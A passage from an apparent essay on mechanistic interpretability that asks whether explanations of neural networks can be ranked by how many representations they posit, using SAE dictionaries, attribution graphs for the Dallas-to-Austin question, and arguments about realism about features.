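Splitting can also save bits without lowering the error. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two dictionaries. One has a latent for feature A and a latent for feature B. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-latent dictionary always has a lower L0, because an input with both features activates one latent instead of two. Suppose each feature occurs on 10% of inputs and the code records separately whether each latent is active.

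| Inputs with both features | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the features are independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

The shorter description keeps independent features separate and combines features that usually occur together. The descriptions differ in length because each latent is coded on its own. A code that took account of which latents occur together would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, about 0.680 in the second row, because both describe the same four situations.

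A suitable code can also discourage absorption. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, an SAE that minimises L0 learns one latent for birds and another for all other animals. If half of the inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, reporting the two latents separately takes 1.62 bits per input. Reporting whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits, although more latents are active on average. Similarly, a code could report "starts with S" before "short", so there would be less pressure for the latent for "short" to absorb the first letter. However, the sender has to know which feature depends on which.

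### The price of colours and shapes

The coloured shapes example shows how much the result depends on the code. Suppose every active latent has strength 1, so a message only has to specify which latents are active. Specifying one latent of nine takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. There are 15 ways to choose two latents of six, so specifying a pair takes log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits. The nine-latent dictionary therefore uses 0.74 fewer bits per input. Its three extra directions take 3 × 768 × 16 = 36,864 bits to describe, so its total description becomes shorter after about 50,000 inputs.

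Six of the 15 pairs never occur, because they consist of two colours or two shapes. If the sender and receiver agree in advance that every input has one colour and one shape, naming both takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as naming one latent of nine. The six-latent dictionary then always takes fewer bits in total, because it has three fewer directions. The table gives the total number of bits, including those for the dictionary.

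| Inputs | Nine latents | Six latents, any two | Six latents, one colour and one shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 142,291 | 112,797 | 105,427 |
| 100,000 | 427,585 | 464,417 | 390,721 |

With the code that allows any two latents, the result also depends on the precision of the directions. At 8 bits per number instead of 16, the nine-latent dictionary would have the shorter description after about 25,000 inputs. Each of these choices can change which dictionary has the shorter description, even though the network and the activations stay the same.

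In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of advance agreement for features with several dimensions. They group directions into blocks that are active or inactive as a whole. To describe an activation vector, they add up the bits needed to name the active blocks, give the position within each block and correct the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. If 8 of 4,096 blocks are active and each block has three directions, naming the active blocks takes about 81 bits. An ordinary SAE with the same 12,288 directions, 24 of them active, would need about 247 bits to name the active directions, because any 24 can be active together.

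On activations from Meta's image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues got shorter descriptions with blocks than with single directions. With one of their three methods, the best size was two to four directions per block. Nearby sizes gave similar results, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. The length of a description in bits also depends on how much error they allow. Image classification still worked when the activations kept about 80% of their variance, while judging depth needed about 90%.

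Blocks can change a count considerably. In InceptionV1, an older image model, separate neurons and SAE latents respond to curves at different angles, but a single block responds to curves at every angle. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents are a product of the method, not of the network. Describing the curves with one block takes fewer bits, which supports treating the angle as one feature but doesn't show that the network uses the block as a whole. Showing this would require interventions like those on the weekday circle.

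### Charging for pieces by size

Some methods penalise extra parts during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a loss that penalises both the strength of active latents and the use of each direction. The penalty for using a direction is its greatest strength on any input. If the latent for plural subjects splits into one for regular plurals and one for irregular plurals, and both reach the original's full strength, this penalty doubles. But if it splits into two identical latents that are always active together at half the original's strength, the penalty stays the same, although the plain count rises.

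*Interpretability in Parameter Space* avoids some of this trouble by penalising a network's components according to their size. The method is designed to minimise the description length of the components that the network uses on each input, and it penalises the total rank of their weight matrices. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of simple matrices, each with one input direction and one output direction, that add up to it. An active component of rank 2 therefore receives the same penalty as two active components of rank 1. Splitting it in two leaves the penalty unchanged if the network uses both parts on that input, and lowers the penalty if the network uses only one. The penalty thus measures the total rank that an explanation uses on an input, however many pieces the researcher divides it into.

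### Intrinsic dimension and participation ratio

Intrinsic dimension doesn't use latents, so splitting a latent has no effect on it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines it as the minimum number of dimensions needed to describe the data with minimal loss of information. Points on a circle lie in a plane, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because an angle is enough to locate each of them.

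TwoNN, a common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, uses the distances from each activation vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points have d dimensions and are about equally dense around each vector, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^−d. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, a quarter of the points on a surface, and about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions. Researchers choose the value of d that best fits the measured distances.

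*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that in language models of several sizes, intrinsic dimension rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle or later layers and then falls. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports peaks of about 20 in six language models whose activation vectors have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. One of the six was GPT-2 Small, for which Leask and colleagues trained a dictionary of 98,304 latents.

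A layer's intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than its number of features. Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features, with 20 active at a time in varying strengths. Nearby activation vectors will mostly have the same 20 features active and differ in how strongly each one is active. The intrinsic dimension would then be about 20.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the activations vary in different directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the variation along each is uncorrelated with the others, then

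participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The participation ratio is 3 when variance is equal in three directions, and 2.67 when the variances are in the proportions 2, 1 and 1. It is 2 for a circle, which varies equally in both directions of its plane, although a circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

Both measures pass the splitting test, but neither identifies what the network represents. For the coloured shapes, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries reproduce the same nine activation vectors, so they have the same participation ratio. If the colour and shape directions are all at right angles and have equal lengths, the ratio is 4, because the three colours form a triangle in one plane and the three shapes form a triangle in another. This doesn't match the number of latents in either dictionary. Similarly, if one network represented the grammatical number of the latest noun along a single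 direction and another represented that of the subject in the same way, the two representations would have the same dimension despite their different contents.

The participation ratio also can't exceed the number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues considered a measure based on the variances of the latents, but rejected it because it has the same limit and so can't detect superposition.

These measures are more informative when researchers apply them to one feature at a time, because they then show how complicated each feature is, which a plain count of blocks leaves out. Fel and colleagues allowed each block up to 16 directions and found that the average block used only about three, by a measure similar to the participation ratio.

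### Adjustable parameters

Akaike's criterion doesn't count representations at all. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike wanted to estimate how accurately a model will predict new data. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the data it was built on perfectly and still predict badly, because it also fits accidents in those data. One form of his estimate is

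ln L − k,

where L is the probability of the data when the parameters have their best-fitting values, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike proved that, under his assumptions, the estimate is neither too high nor too low on average.

Sober uses this result to explain why simplicity can matter in science. If a theory with fewer adjustable parameters fits the data nearly as well, it will probably predict new data better, and the argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. The result gives a reason to prefer theories with fewer adjustable parameters, but not theories that posit fewer things.

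These two preferences can conflict, as they do in the case of the thirsty rats. The theory without thirst has nine adjustable strengths, one for each link. The theory with thirst has six, but they amount to only five independent parameters, because doubling every treatment's effect on thirst and halving thirst's effect on every measurement would leave the predictions the same. Akaike's criterion therefore gives a smaller penalty to the theory with thirst, even though it has an extra internal state. The theory without thirst scores better only if its ln L is higher by more than 4, which means making the data more than about 55 times as probable.

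A parameter is a number that researchers adjust to fit data, while a representation is a state that stands for something. The network in the earlier example first stored only "Dogs have fur", then also stored that "Cats have gills" is false. This doubled the number of stored contents, but the network still had two parameters, its adjustable weights.

Akaike's criterion passes the splitting test. If an explanation replaces "plural" with "regular plural" and "irregular plural" but gives both the same link strengths, k doesn't change. If the strengths can differ, k rises, and the split improves the score only if it improves the fit enough.

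The criterion doesn't reproduce the original count for verb agreement, though. Suppose the nearest-noun explanation has one adjustable number, which sets how much a plural noun raises the probability of "are". The subject explanation could also have just one, for the effect of a plural subject, if its rule for finding the subject has no adjustable numbers. The two explanations would then get the same score on sentences they both fit, although the subject explanation includes one more representation.

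## One answer explained by recall or by reasoning in steps

A language model asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will probably write "Austin". Two explanations predict this answer. One is recall, in which the model has learned to link Dallas and the request for its state's capital directly to Austin, perhaps because its training text contained similar sentences. The other is stepwise reasoning, in which the model first represents Texas and then uses Texas to find the capital.

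### 2,000 links or 700

Suppose a model knows 500 cities in 50 states and can answer four questions about each city's state (its capital, governor, largest river and motto). Direct recall needs a link for every pair of city and question, or 500 × 4 = 2,000 links. The stepwise explanation needs a link from each city to its state and from each state to its four answers, or 500 + 50 × 4 = 700 links. It also needs 50 representations of states that direct recall doesn't need. Both explanations need representations of the cities, questions and answers, so these don't affect the comparison.

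As with thirst, an added state saves links only if it does enough work:

| Questions per state | Links for direct recall | Links for the stepwise explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 550 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

If the model answered questions only about capitals, direct recall would need fewer representations and fewer links than the stepwise explanation. With two or more kinds of question, direct recall still needs fewer representations, but the stepwise explanation needs fewer links.

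The model might also use both recall and reasoning in steps. If it had every direct link and every step, it would need 2,700 links and 50 representations of states, so this explanation is the least simple by both counts.

### How an attribution graph is built

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025).

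The method starts by replacing the model's feedforward neurons with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. The resulting replacement model is easier to interpret but doesn't always give the same answers as the original. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on each token. When Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model for a smaller model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of their test prompts.

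To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, this model corrects the transcoder's errors and keeps the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. Its output on that prompt then matches the original model's exactly. But each correction enters as an error node, which affects later steps and is itself unexplained.

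The attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect one another. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of a link is the activation of its source node multiplied by a weight. For example, if a Dallas latent has an activation of 2 and its weight to a Texas latent is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the Texas latent's input.

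The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the answer. The threshold they choose determines how many remain. For a prompt that ends in an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues tried four thresholds, which left 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes, an almost ninefold range before anyone had interpreted them. As the graph shrank, a score for how much of the nodes' input it accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

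Finally, the researchers group together by hand latents that play the same role on the prompt, even if they differ in other ways. They call these groups supernodes. For example, one of the Texas latents responds to text about law and government in Texas, which hardly matters when the question is about the capital. On a question about Texan courts, it might belong in its own group. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before testing them, so they couldn't pick the groups that gave the best results.

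### From Austin to Sacramento

In the simplified graph, a Dallas group activates a Texas group, and a "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both support a "say Austin" group.

Lindsey and colleagues tested these links in the original model by inhibiting one group of latents at a time, setting the latents to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group but hardly affected the Texas group. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

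They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California latents. When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

Direct recall alone doesn't predict this result, because it includes no representation of a state to swap. The swap mainly shows that the model can get from a state to its capital. The inhibition tests support the earlier step from Dallas to Texas, since the Texas representation weakened when the Dallas one did. But setting latents to negative values alters the model's computation more than switching them off would, so these tests don't show how much Texas usually contributes to the answer.

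### The direct path

Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive links from Dallas latents to Austin latents. The evidence supports their conclusion that, for Dallas, the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

The evidence for the shortcut is weaker than the evidence for the steps, because it comes from links in the graph and so depends more on the replacement model. A more direct test would inhibit Dallas while holding the Texas latents at their usual strength. If "Austin" still became less likely, some of Dallas's influence would have to bypass those latents.

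The transcoder itself can create shortcuts. A LessWrong post, *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, describes a toy model whose workings were known. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite its chains of several steps as sums of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties could encourage them to do so. Suppose a model represents Dallas in an early layer and Texas in a later one. A transcoder can learn a latent for each, or it can use the Dallas latent alone to write the information about Texas into the later layer. The second solution needs one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty can favor it and make reasoning in steps look like recall. The post reports only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

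Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar effect with the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents, while a cross-layer transcoder reduced them to latents in the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which did not appear in the cross-layer transcoder's graph. If the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph leaves out part of the model's computation.

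Even so, it wouldn't be surprising if a model used both recall and step-by-step reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models normally solve a problem by several methods at once. People look for a few simple principles partly because they can't keep a thousand separate rules in mind, a limit that language models don't have.

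Beckmann and Queloz also describe a network that changed from recall to a general method. Researchers trained it to add numbers modulo 113, where the total restarts from 0 at 113. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. By then it had learned to add numbers as rotations around a circle. The improvement occurred only in training runs that penalised large weights. Choosing the explanation with fewer stored facts would have been wrong early in training and right later, although the network's answers to the training examples were the same.

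### The same question in other models

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Half required a US state as the intermediate step and half a country. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the latents into groups based on descriptions of them. It found a group for the intermediate step on 97 questions, and Patel and colleagues found suitable latents by hand on two of the other three. Setting the group's strength to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely.

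This is good evidence that the step isn't peculiar to Dallas or to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patel and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, so the criticism of cross-layer transcoders doesn't apply. They also set the latents to zero rather than to a negative value. GPT-5 mini was given the question when it grouped the latents, which may have biased the grouping toward a state or country, but that wouldn't explain why changing the group changed the answer.

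Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied the Dallas question itself on Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder. They took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to Austin by activating groups of latents from the Dallas graph. This worked for 38 states with handmade groups, 40 with automatically made ones, and none with random latents. But they counted a swap as a success if any combination of the city, state and answer groups produced Austin. Some swaps may have succeeded because the researchers activated Austin latents directly, so these results are weaker evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

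*ADAG: Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs* (2026) groups a model's neurons instead of latents. Its method produced at least 45 groups for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Many were about other states and their capitals and hardly affected the answer. Changing one group related to capitals made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93%. We would expect this if the model had already represented Texas, though it might simply associate Texas with Dallas.

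### Counting Texas again

The number of latents in a group depends on how many the researcher includes. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas question had 1,182 latents. The hand-made version put 21 of them into five groups, or about 4 per group. The automatic version put 458 into eight groups, or about 57 per group.

Patel and colleagues found that the number of groups changed less than the number of latents. On 15 graphs for various prompts, they had GPT-5 mini group only the 50 most influential latents, then all of them. The average number of groups rose from 7.1 to 8.3, while the average size of a group rose from about 4 latents to 26. But their instructions partly explain this, because they told GPT-5 mini to add new groups only rarely. They also had it merge equivalent groups at the end, and without that step the average was 11.1.

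A larger dictionary can also divide a group more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents became less general as the dictionary grew.

Suppose that in the imagined model each state has one hand-made group of four latents, which a larger dictionary splits into twelve. Suppose also that every latent for a city links to every latent for its state, and that every latent for a state links to every latent for each answer. Each cell in the table gives the number for direct recall, then the number for the stepwise explanation.

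| How we count a state | State representations | Links if only states are divided | Links if cities, states and answers are all divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-made group | 0 and 50 | 2,000 and 700 | 2,000 and 700 |
| Four latents | 0 and 200 | 2,000 and 2,800 | 32,000 and 11,200 |
| Twelve latents from a larger dictionary | 0 and 600 | 2,000 and 8,400 | 288,000 and 100,800 |

Direct recall has no state representations, so it always has fewer of them than the stepwise explanation, however finely we divide the states. The comparison of links depends on what we divide. If we divide only the states, the stepwise explanation loses its advantage once each state has three latents, since 3 × 700 is more than 2,000. If we divide cities, states and answers equally, the stepwise explanation always needs 35% as many links as direct recall. An analyst who used latents for Texas but hand-made groups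 for Dallas and Austin would reverse the result by mixing units.

Even with consistent units, the number of links depends on how many questions each latent serves. Suppose the four Texas latents each serve a different question, so that one is active only when the question is about the capital, another only when it is about the governor, and so on. If each city and answer still counts as one unit, the stepwise explanation needs 500 × 4 links from cities to latents and 200 from latents to answers. The total of 2,200 is more than direct recall needs, because a state's latents would no longer save links by serving several questions. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the latents that change the answer about the capital also change the answers about the governor and the river.

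Researchers believe that the model represents Texas because changing the Texas latents changed the answer, not because of any of these counts. If the model answered questions only about capitals, direct recall would need fewer representations and fewer links, but the change from Austin to Sacramento would be just as good evidence for the stepwise explanation.

### What the error could hide

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The groups in a simplified graph leave out more because they contain only some of the latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the hand-made groups for the Dallas question carried 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, and the automatic groups carried 53%. The rest might include more representations of Texas, a stronger direct path or another way of finding the answer.

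Finding additional direct links in the missing part wouldn't undo the evidence that Texas contributes to the answer. But it could show that the shortcut contributes more than the steps do, and it would change the number of links and representations. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against direct recall alone, but they can't establish that the model uses only the steps.

The graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns. If the model attends from "capital" back to "Dallas", the graph can show what information moves between the words but not why the model attended there. An explanation that counted the choice of where to attend as another step would need more links than the graph contains.

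We also can't assume that other questions work like the one about Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes.

A larger dictionary would reduce the reconstruction error, but it might not give a truer account of the steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. With larger dictionaries, the effects in the two models matched slightly less well in direction and much less well in size.

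## Whether uncertain counts defeat the ranking of explanations

In the example with 500 cities, counting links favoured stepwise reasoning when each state counted as one group, and direct recall when we divided each state into four latents. A critic of counting can build a general argument on reversals like this:

1. We can rank two explanations by number only if we have comparable counts of the representations they posit.
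2. Those counts depend on choices that the network doesn't settle, such as the size of a dictionary.
3. For some pairs of explanations, acceptable choices give opposite orders.
4. For those pairs, the number of representations gives no ranking.

The conclusion follows if there is no reason to prefer one of the acceptable choices over the others. It applies to only some pairs of explanations, so its importance depends on how many.

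### How far each step holds

Two counts can be compared even if neither is exact. Nobody can say exactly how many hills Wales has, because it is unclear where one hill ends and the next begins, but it has more than the Netherlands by any reasonable definition. Similarly, explanation A ranks above explanation B if A posits fewer representations than B under every acceptable counting method. If three methods give counts of 2, 20 and 200 for A and 3, 30 and 300 for B, A has fewer representations under each method, even though its count varies a hundredfold.

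The second step rests on the evidence that dictionary size, sparsity settings and random seeds all change the list of features. The problem also arises in other sciences. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, review the use of parsimony across the sciences and note that it is often unclear what counts as a component of a scientific model. But the second step shows only that present methods don't determine which dictionary to use. A new test might rule out some dictionaries, and each one it rules out makes a reversal of the ranking less likely. Some are already unacceptable, such as a dictionary with a separate latent for each possible text, which would make every explanation posit a single representation.

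The third step requires the ranking to reverse for the particular pair of explanations being compared. Suppose a language model writes stories about a shop that is closed at weekends, quiet on Mondays and busy on other days. One explanation is that the model represents the day of the week. Another is that it represents only two yes-or-no features, "weekend" and "Monday".

| What one counts | Day of the week | "Weekend" and "Monday" |
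|---|---|---|
| Features that can't be split | 1 | 2 |
| Latents, if each day has its own | 7 | 2 |

Both ways of counting have some support from the experiments on weekday circles, and they give opposite orders.

Reversals are less likely when the two counts differ by a large factor. Suppose A posits a items, B posits b different items, and a method divides each of A's items into r parts on average and each of B's into s parts. A has fewer parts only if a × r is less than b × s. In the shop example, A starts with half as many items as B, so the order reverses once A's items divide into more than twice as many parts each as B's. If A started with 1 item and B with 40, A's item would have to divide into more than 40 times as many parts as each of B's for the order to reverse.

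Uneven division is a real possibility even for grammatical number. *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) describes using SAEs to study how small Pythia models handle relative clauses. Several latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural, but many seemed to have a narrower role when Smith looked at the texts that activated them most strongly. If a model used five such latents to represent the grammatical number of the latest noun and only two for that of the subject, the nearest-noun explanation of verb agreement could lose its advantage.

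The fourth step doesn't make the two explanations equally good, because other evidence may still favour one of them. Agreement among most of the acceptable methods is weak evidence unless we have a reason to weight the methods a certain way, because the majority depends on how we list them. If a researcher trained SAEs of ten sizes and tried only one way of grouping latents into blocks, ten of the eleven counts would come from SAEs.

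### When one explanation contains the other

The order can't reverse through finer division if one explanation posits everything its rival does and something more. Suppose A says that a model uses recall to answer the question about Dallas, and B says that it uses recall and also reasons through Texas. Then

N_c(B) = N_c(A) + N_c(the extra steps).

Two explanations are nested when one contains all the steps of the other plus some extra ones. Dividing "Dallas" into four latents or twelve then adds the same amount to both counts, and the extra steps always include at least one representation.

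Merging representations can hide the difference between nested explanations. If a network represents only the colour of a shape, one latent might be active on each picture. If it represents both colour and shape, there might still be only one active latent, because a dictionary can have a separate latent for each combination. The larger explanation then has the same number of active latents as the smaller one.

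Probability also favours the smaller of two nested claims, without any counting:

P(A and the extra steps) ≤ P(A).

This holds regardless of the evidence, but only if A leaves open whether the extra steps exist, so A can be "the model uses recall" but not "the model uses recall and nothing else". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model uses recall alone with probability 0.2, steps alone with 0.2, and both with 0.6.

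| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model uses recall | 0.8 |
| The model uses recall and steps | 0.6 |
| The model uses only recall | 0.2 |

A critic who says that a model merely recalls its answers is making the claim in the last row, which is a third as probable here as the claim that the model both recalls its answers and performs the extra steps. Probability alone therefore supports withholding judgement about the extra steps, but not denying them. Morgan's canon likewise has a cautious reading, on which psychologists should withhold judgement about the higher faculty, and a stronger one, on which they should deny it.

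Anyone who denies that a mechanism exists needs a reason to expect few mechanisms. Dubova and colleagues find that simpler models predict better when their simplifying assumptions are reliable. If most drugs have no effect on a disease, it is reasonable to assume that an untested drug has none. But aspirin acts on the body in several known ways, so a model that includes several side effects may predict better than one that includes none.

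Language models seem to be more like aspirin, in that several mechanisms contribute to one result. According to Beckmann and Queloz, their architecture, capacity for memorising and training objective do little to limit how many mechanisms they develop. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for instance, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, another gives its last two digits as 95, and a third gives its last digit as 5. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of "basketball" and lowers those of the alternatives.

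Training can make a network more likely to end up with only a few mechanisms. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, a penalty on large weights removed memorised answers after the network had developed a general method. Anyone who expects a single mechanism in a large language model would need evidence that its training had a similar effect.

No survey shows how often real rivals are nested, but counting the possible combinations of mechanisms gives a rough idea. If a model might use either or both of two mechanisms, there are three possible explanations: the first alone, the second alone, or both. Two of the three pairs of explanations are nested. This share falls as the number of possible mechanisms grows.

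| Possible mechanisms | Explanations | Pairs | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 57% |
| 5 | 31 | 465 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 522,753 | 11% |

Researchers choose which explanations to compare, and someone who has found one mechanism and wonders whether there is another is comparing nested explanations. But many disputes are between explanations that aren't nested. The nearest-noun explanation isn't part of the subject explanation, because the subject explanation doesn't posit the number of the latest noun. The theory of the thirsty rat adds an internal state but removes nine direct links, so neither theory contains the other.

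For nested explanations, an experiment can often answer the question directly. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers studied the addition network at different points in training. They disabled the general method to see how well memorisation did alone, then disabled everything else to test the general method. In a middle phase, the network had memorised the training examples but was also developing the general method, so "only recall" was becoming false.

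Finding both mechanisms does not show which one controls the answer. In work on syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz cite, models had a circuit that followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to whether the premises were plausible could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruits, even though a list of mechanisms would be the same for both.

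### Whether there is a true number

Researchers could disagree about how many representations a network contains. Realists think such disagreement arises because the researchers' tools fail to find the true number, while anti-realists think it arises because there is no true number.

The realist case starts from the fact that a trained network performs a definite computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover". They propose that every network has an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how its learned structure produces its behaviour on a given set of inputs, and argue that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer, so matching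 only the network's final answers isn't enough.

A realist can explain why two SAEs disagree by saying that both are incomplete. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short online posts, that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the model's prediction loss by only a fraction of a unit. That rise can mean serious damage if the loss started low, since a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Two lists that each contained a random tenth of the same features would share only about a tenth of their entries. We would therefore expect SAEs trained from different seeds to disagree if a true list existed and present methods recovered little of it.

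However, the definition of faithfulness doesn't identify the true list. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes reproduce exactly the same activation vectors, so both match the layer perfectly. A realist would need another test, such as whether later layers use colour without shape. If they do, that favours the six-latent dictionary, but such a test might not give a definite answer for every feature.

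Smith makes the best case on the other side. He distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions, for which he sees considerable evidence, from the strong claim that they represent everything this way. He also questions the assumption that each direction has one simple meaning. "Dog" looks simple, but it could be a compound of all the breeds. If so, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variation on "dog". Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts at all.

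Smith also gives the example of coloured shapes, where a large dictionary would learn nine directions although the model has six. If anything, this example supports realism, because it assumes that six is the correct number.

His argument from tacit representation is stronger. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he points out that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program might have an explicit rule for how knights move, or many circuits and rules of thumb that together produce only legal knight moves. AlphaZero, which plays chess partly by searching through possible moves, may choose one move over another because of the outcome of a long search, and it may have no internal state that represents the reason for that choice. If a language model's knowledge of grammar were like this, we could count it as one representation, many or none.

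Readers of Smith's essay questioned how anyone could test the strong claim. One pointed out that if researchers can't make sense of a direction, the claim may be false, or the direction may represent something people don't understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of separate directions would count against the claim, and he cited the evidence for circular features. He added that defenders could always save the claim by defining "feature" more vaguely.

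Smith also wrote that the strong claim seems to predict that a large enough or well-adjusted SAE would settle on a set of true features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. That now looks too pessimistic, because SAEs have recovered known, independent features from synthetic data, and Peng and colleagues found that most directions in small dictionaries also appeared in larger ones. But some directions didn't, so these results are better evidence that some features are definite than that the total number of features is definite.

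In a later review, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and should have called the essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". His main reason was a possible regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must explain how the feature understands it. This is a serious problem for a theory of understanding, but it doesn't show that the number of features is indefinite. A network could use exactly 40,000 directions even if none of them explained how it understands anything.

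Realists and anti-realists can each be right about different parts of the same network. It may have a definite direction for whether a subject is singular or plural, but no definite number of representations for its knowledge of chess. To compare two explanations, we need to count only the representations they disagree about, so we may be able to rank them if that number is definite, even if the network has no definite total. In other cases, both sides agree that we can't rank the explanations by number at present, but they disagree about whether better tools would help.

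### One dictionary for both explanations

The simplest response is to use the same dictionary to count the representations in both explanations. This prevents anyone from counting latents in one explanation and hand-made groups in the other.

But in the shop example, a dictionary with one latent for each day would favour "weekend" and "Monday", while one that treated the circle as a single block would favour the day of the week. Fixing the dictionary therefore determines the answer without justifying it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also observe that researchers tend to enlarge dictionaries, or allow more active latents, without a clear justification. Researchers could therefore pick the dictionary that gives the result they prefer.

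A researcher who chose the dictionary before seeing any counts couldn't pick one because its counts were favourable, but her choice could still be wrong. It would be better to use several dictionaries and accept a ranking only if it holds in all of them. In the shop example this method would give no ranking, as the argument from uncertain counts implies.

### Kinds of representation

Someone who follows Lewis in counting kinds could count contents and ignore how many vehicles carry them. A larger dictionary with more latents for "plural" then wouldn't automatically increase the count. Williams and colleagues treat contents and vehicles as separate research questions.

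Contents can be as hard to count as latents, though. Smith's question about dogs and greyhounds is about contents, and better tools for finding directions wouldn't answer it.

The behaviour under study may determine whether two representations count as the same kind of content. When a model chooses between "are" and "is", "greyhounds" and "poodles" take the same verb, so we can treat them as one kind. But they differ when the model answers questions about racing. The number of kinds therefore depends on the behaviour, which is acceptable because we are comparing explanations of a particular behaviour.

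However, the reply can remove too many distinctions. The stories about the shop distinguish only weekends, Mondays and other days. If we ignore every finer difference, the day-of-the-week explanation and its rival each have three relevant contents. They tie because we have ignored their disagreement about whether the model also distinguishes Tuesday from Wednesday.

### Separate causal effects

We could instead count only the representations that make a difference to the model's behaviour when we remove them. This would exclude latents that an SAE uses for reconstruction but that hardly affect the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such latents as effectively free parameters.

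Backup mechanisms are a problem for this rule, as Clouseau's second belief was for Clark's test. If recall and stepwise reasoning would each produce "Austin" without the other, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter.

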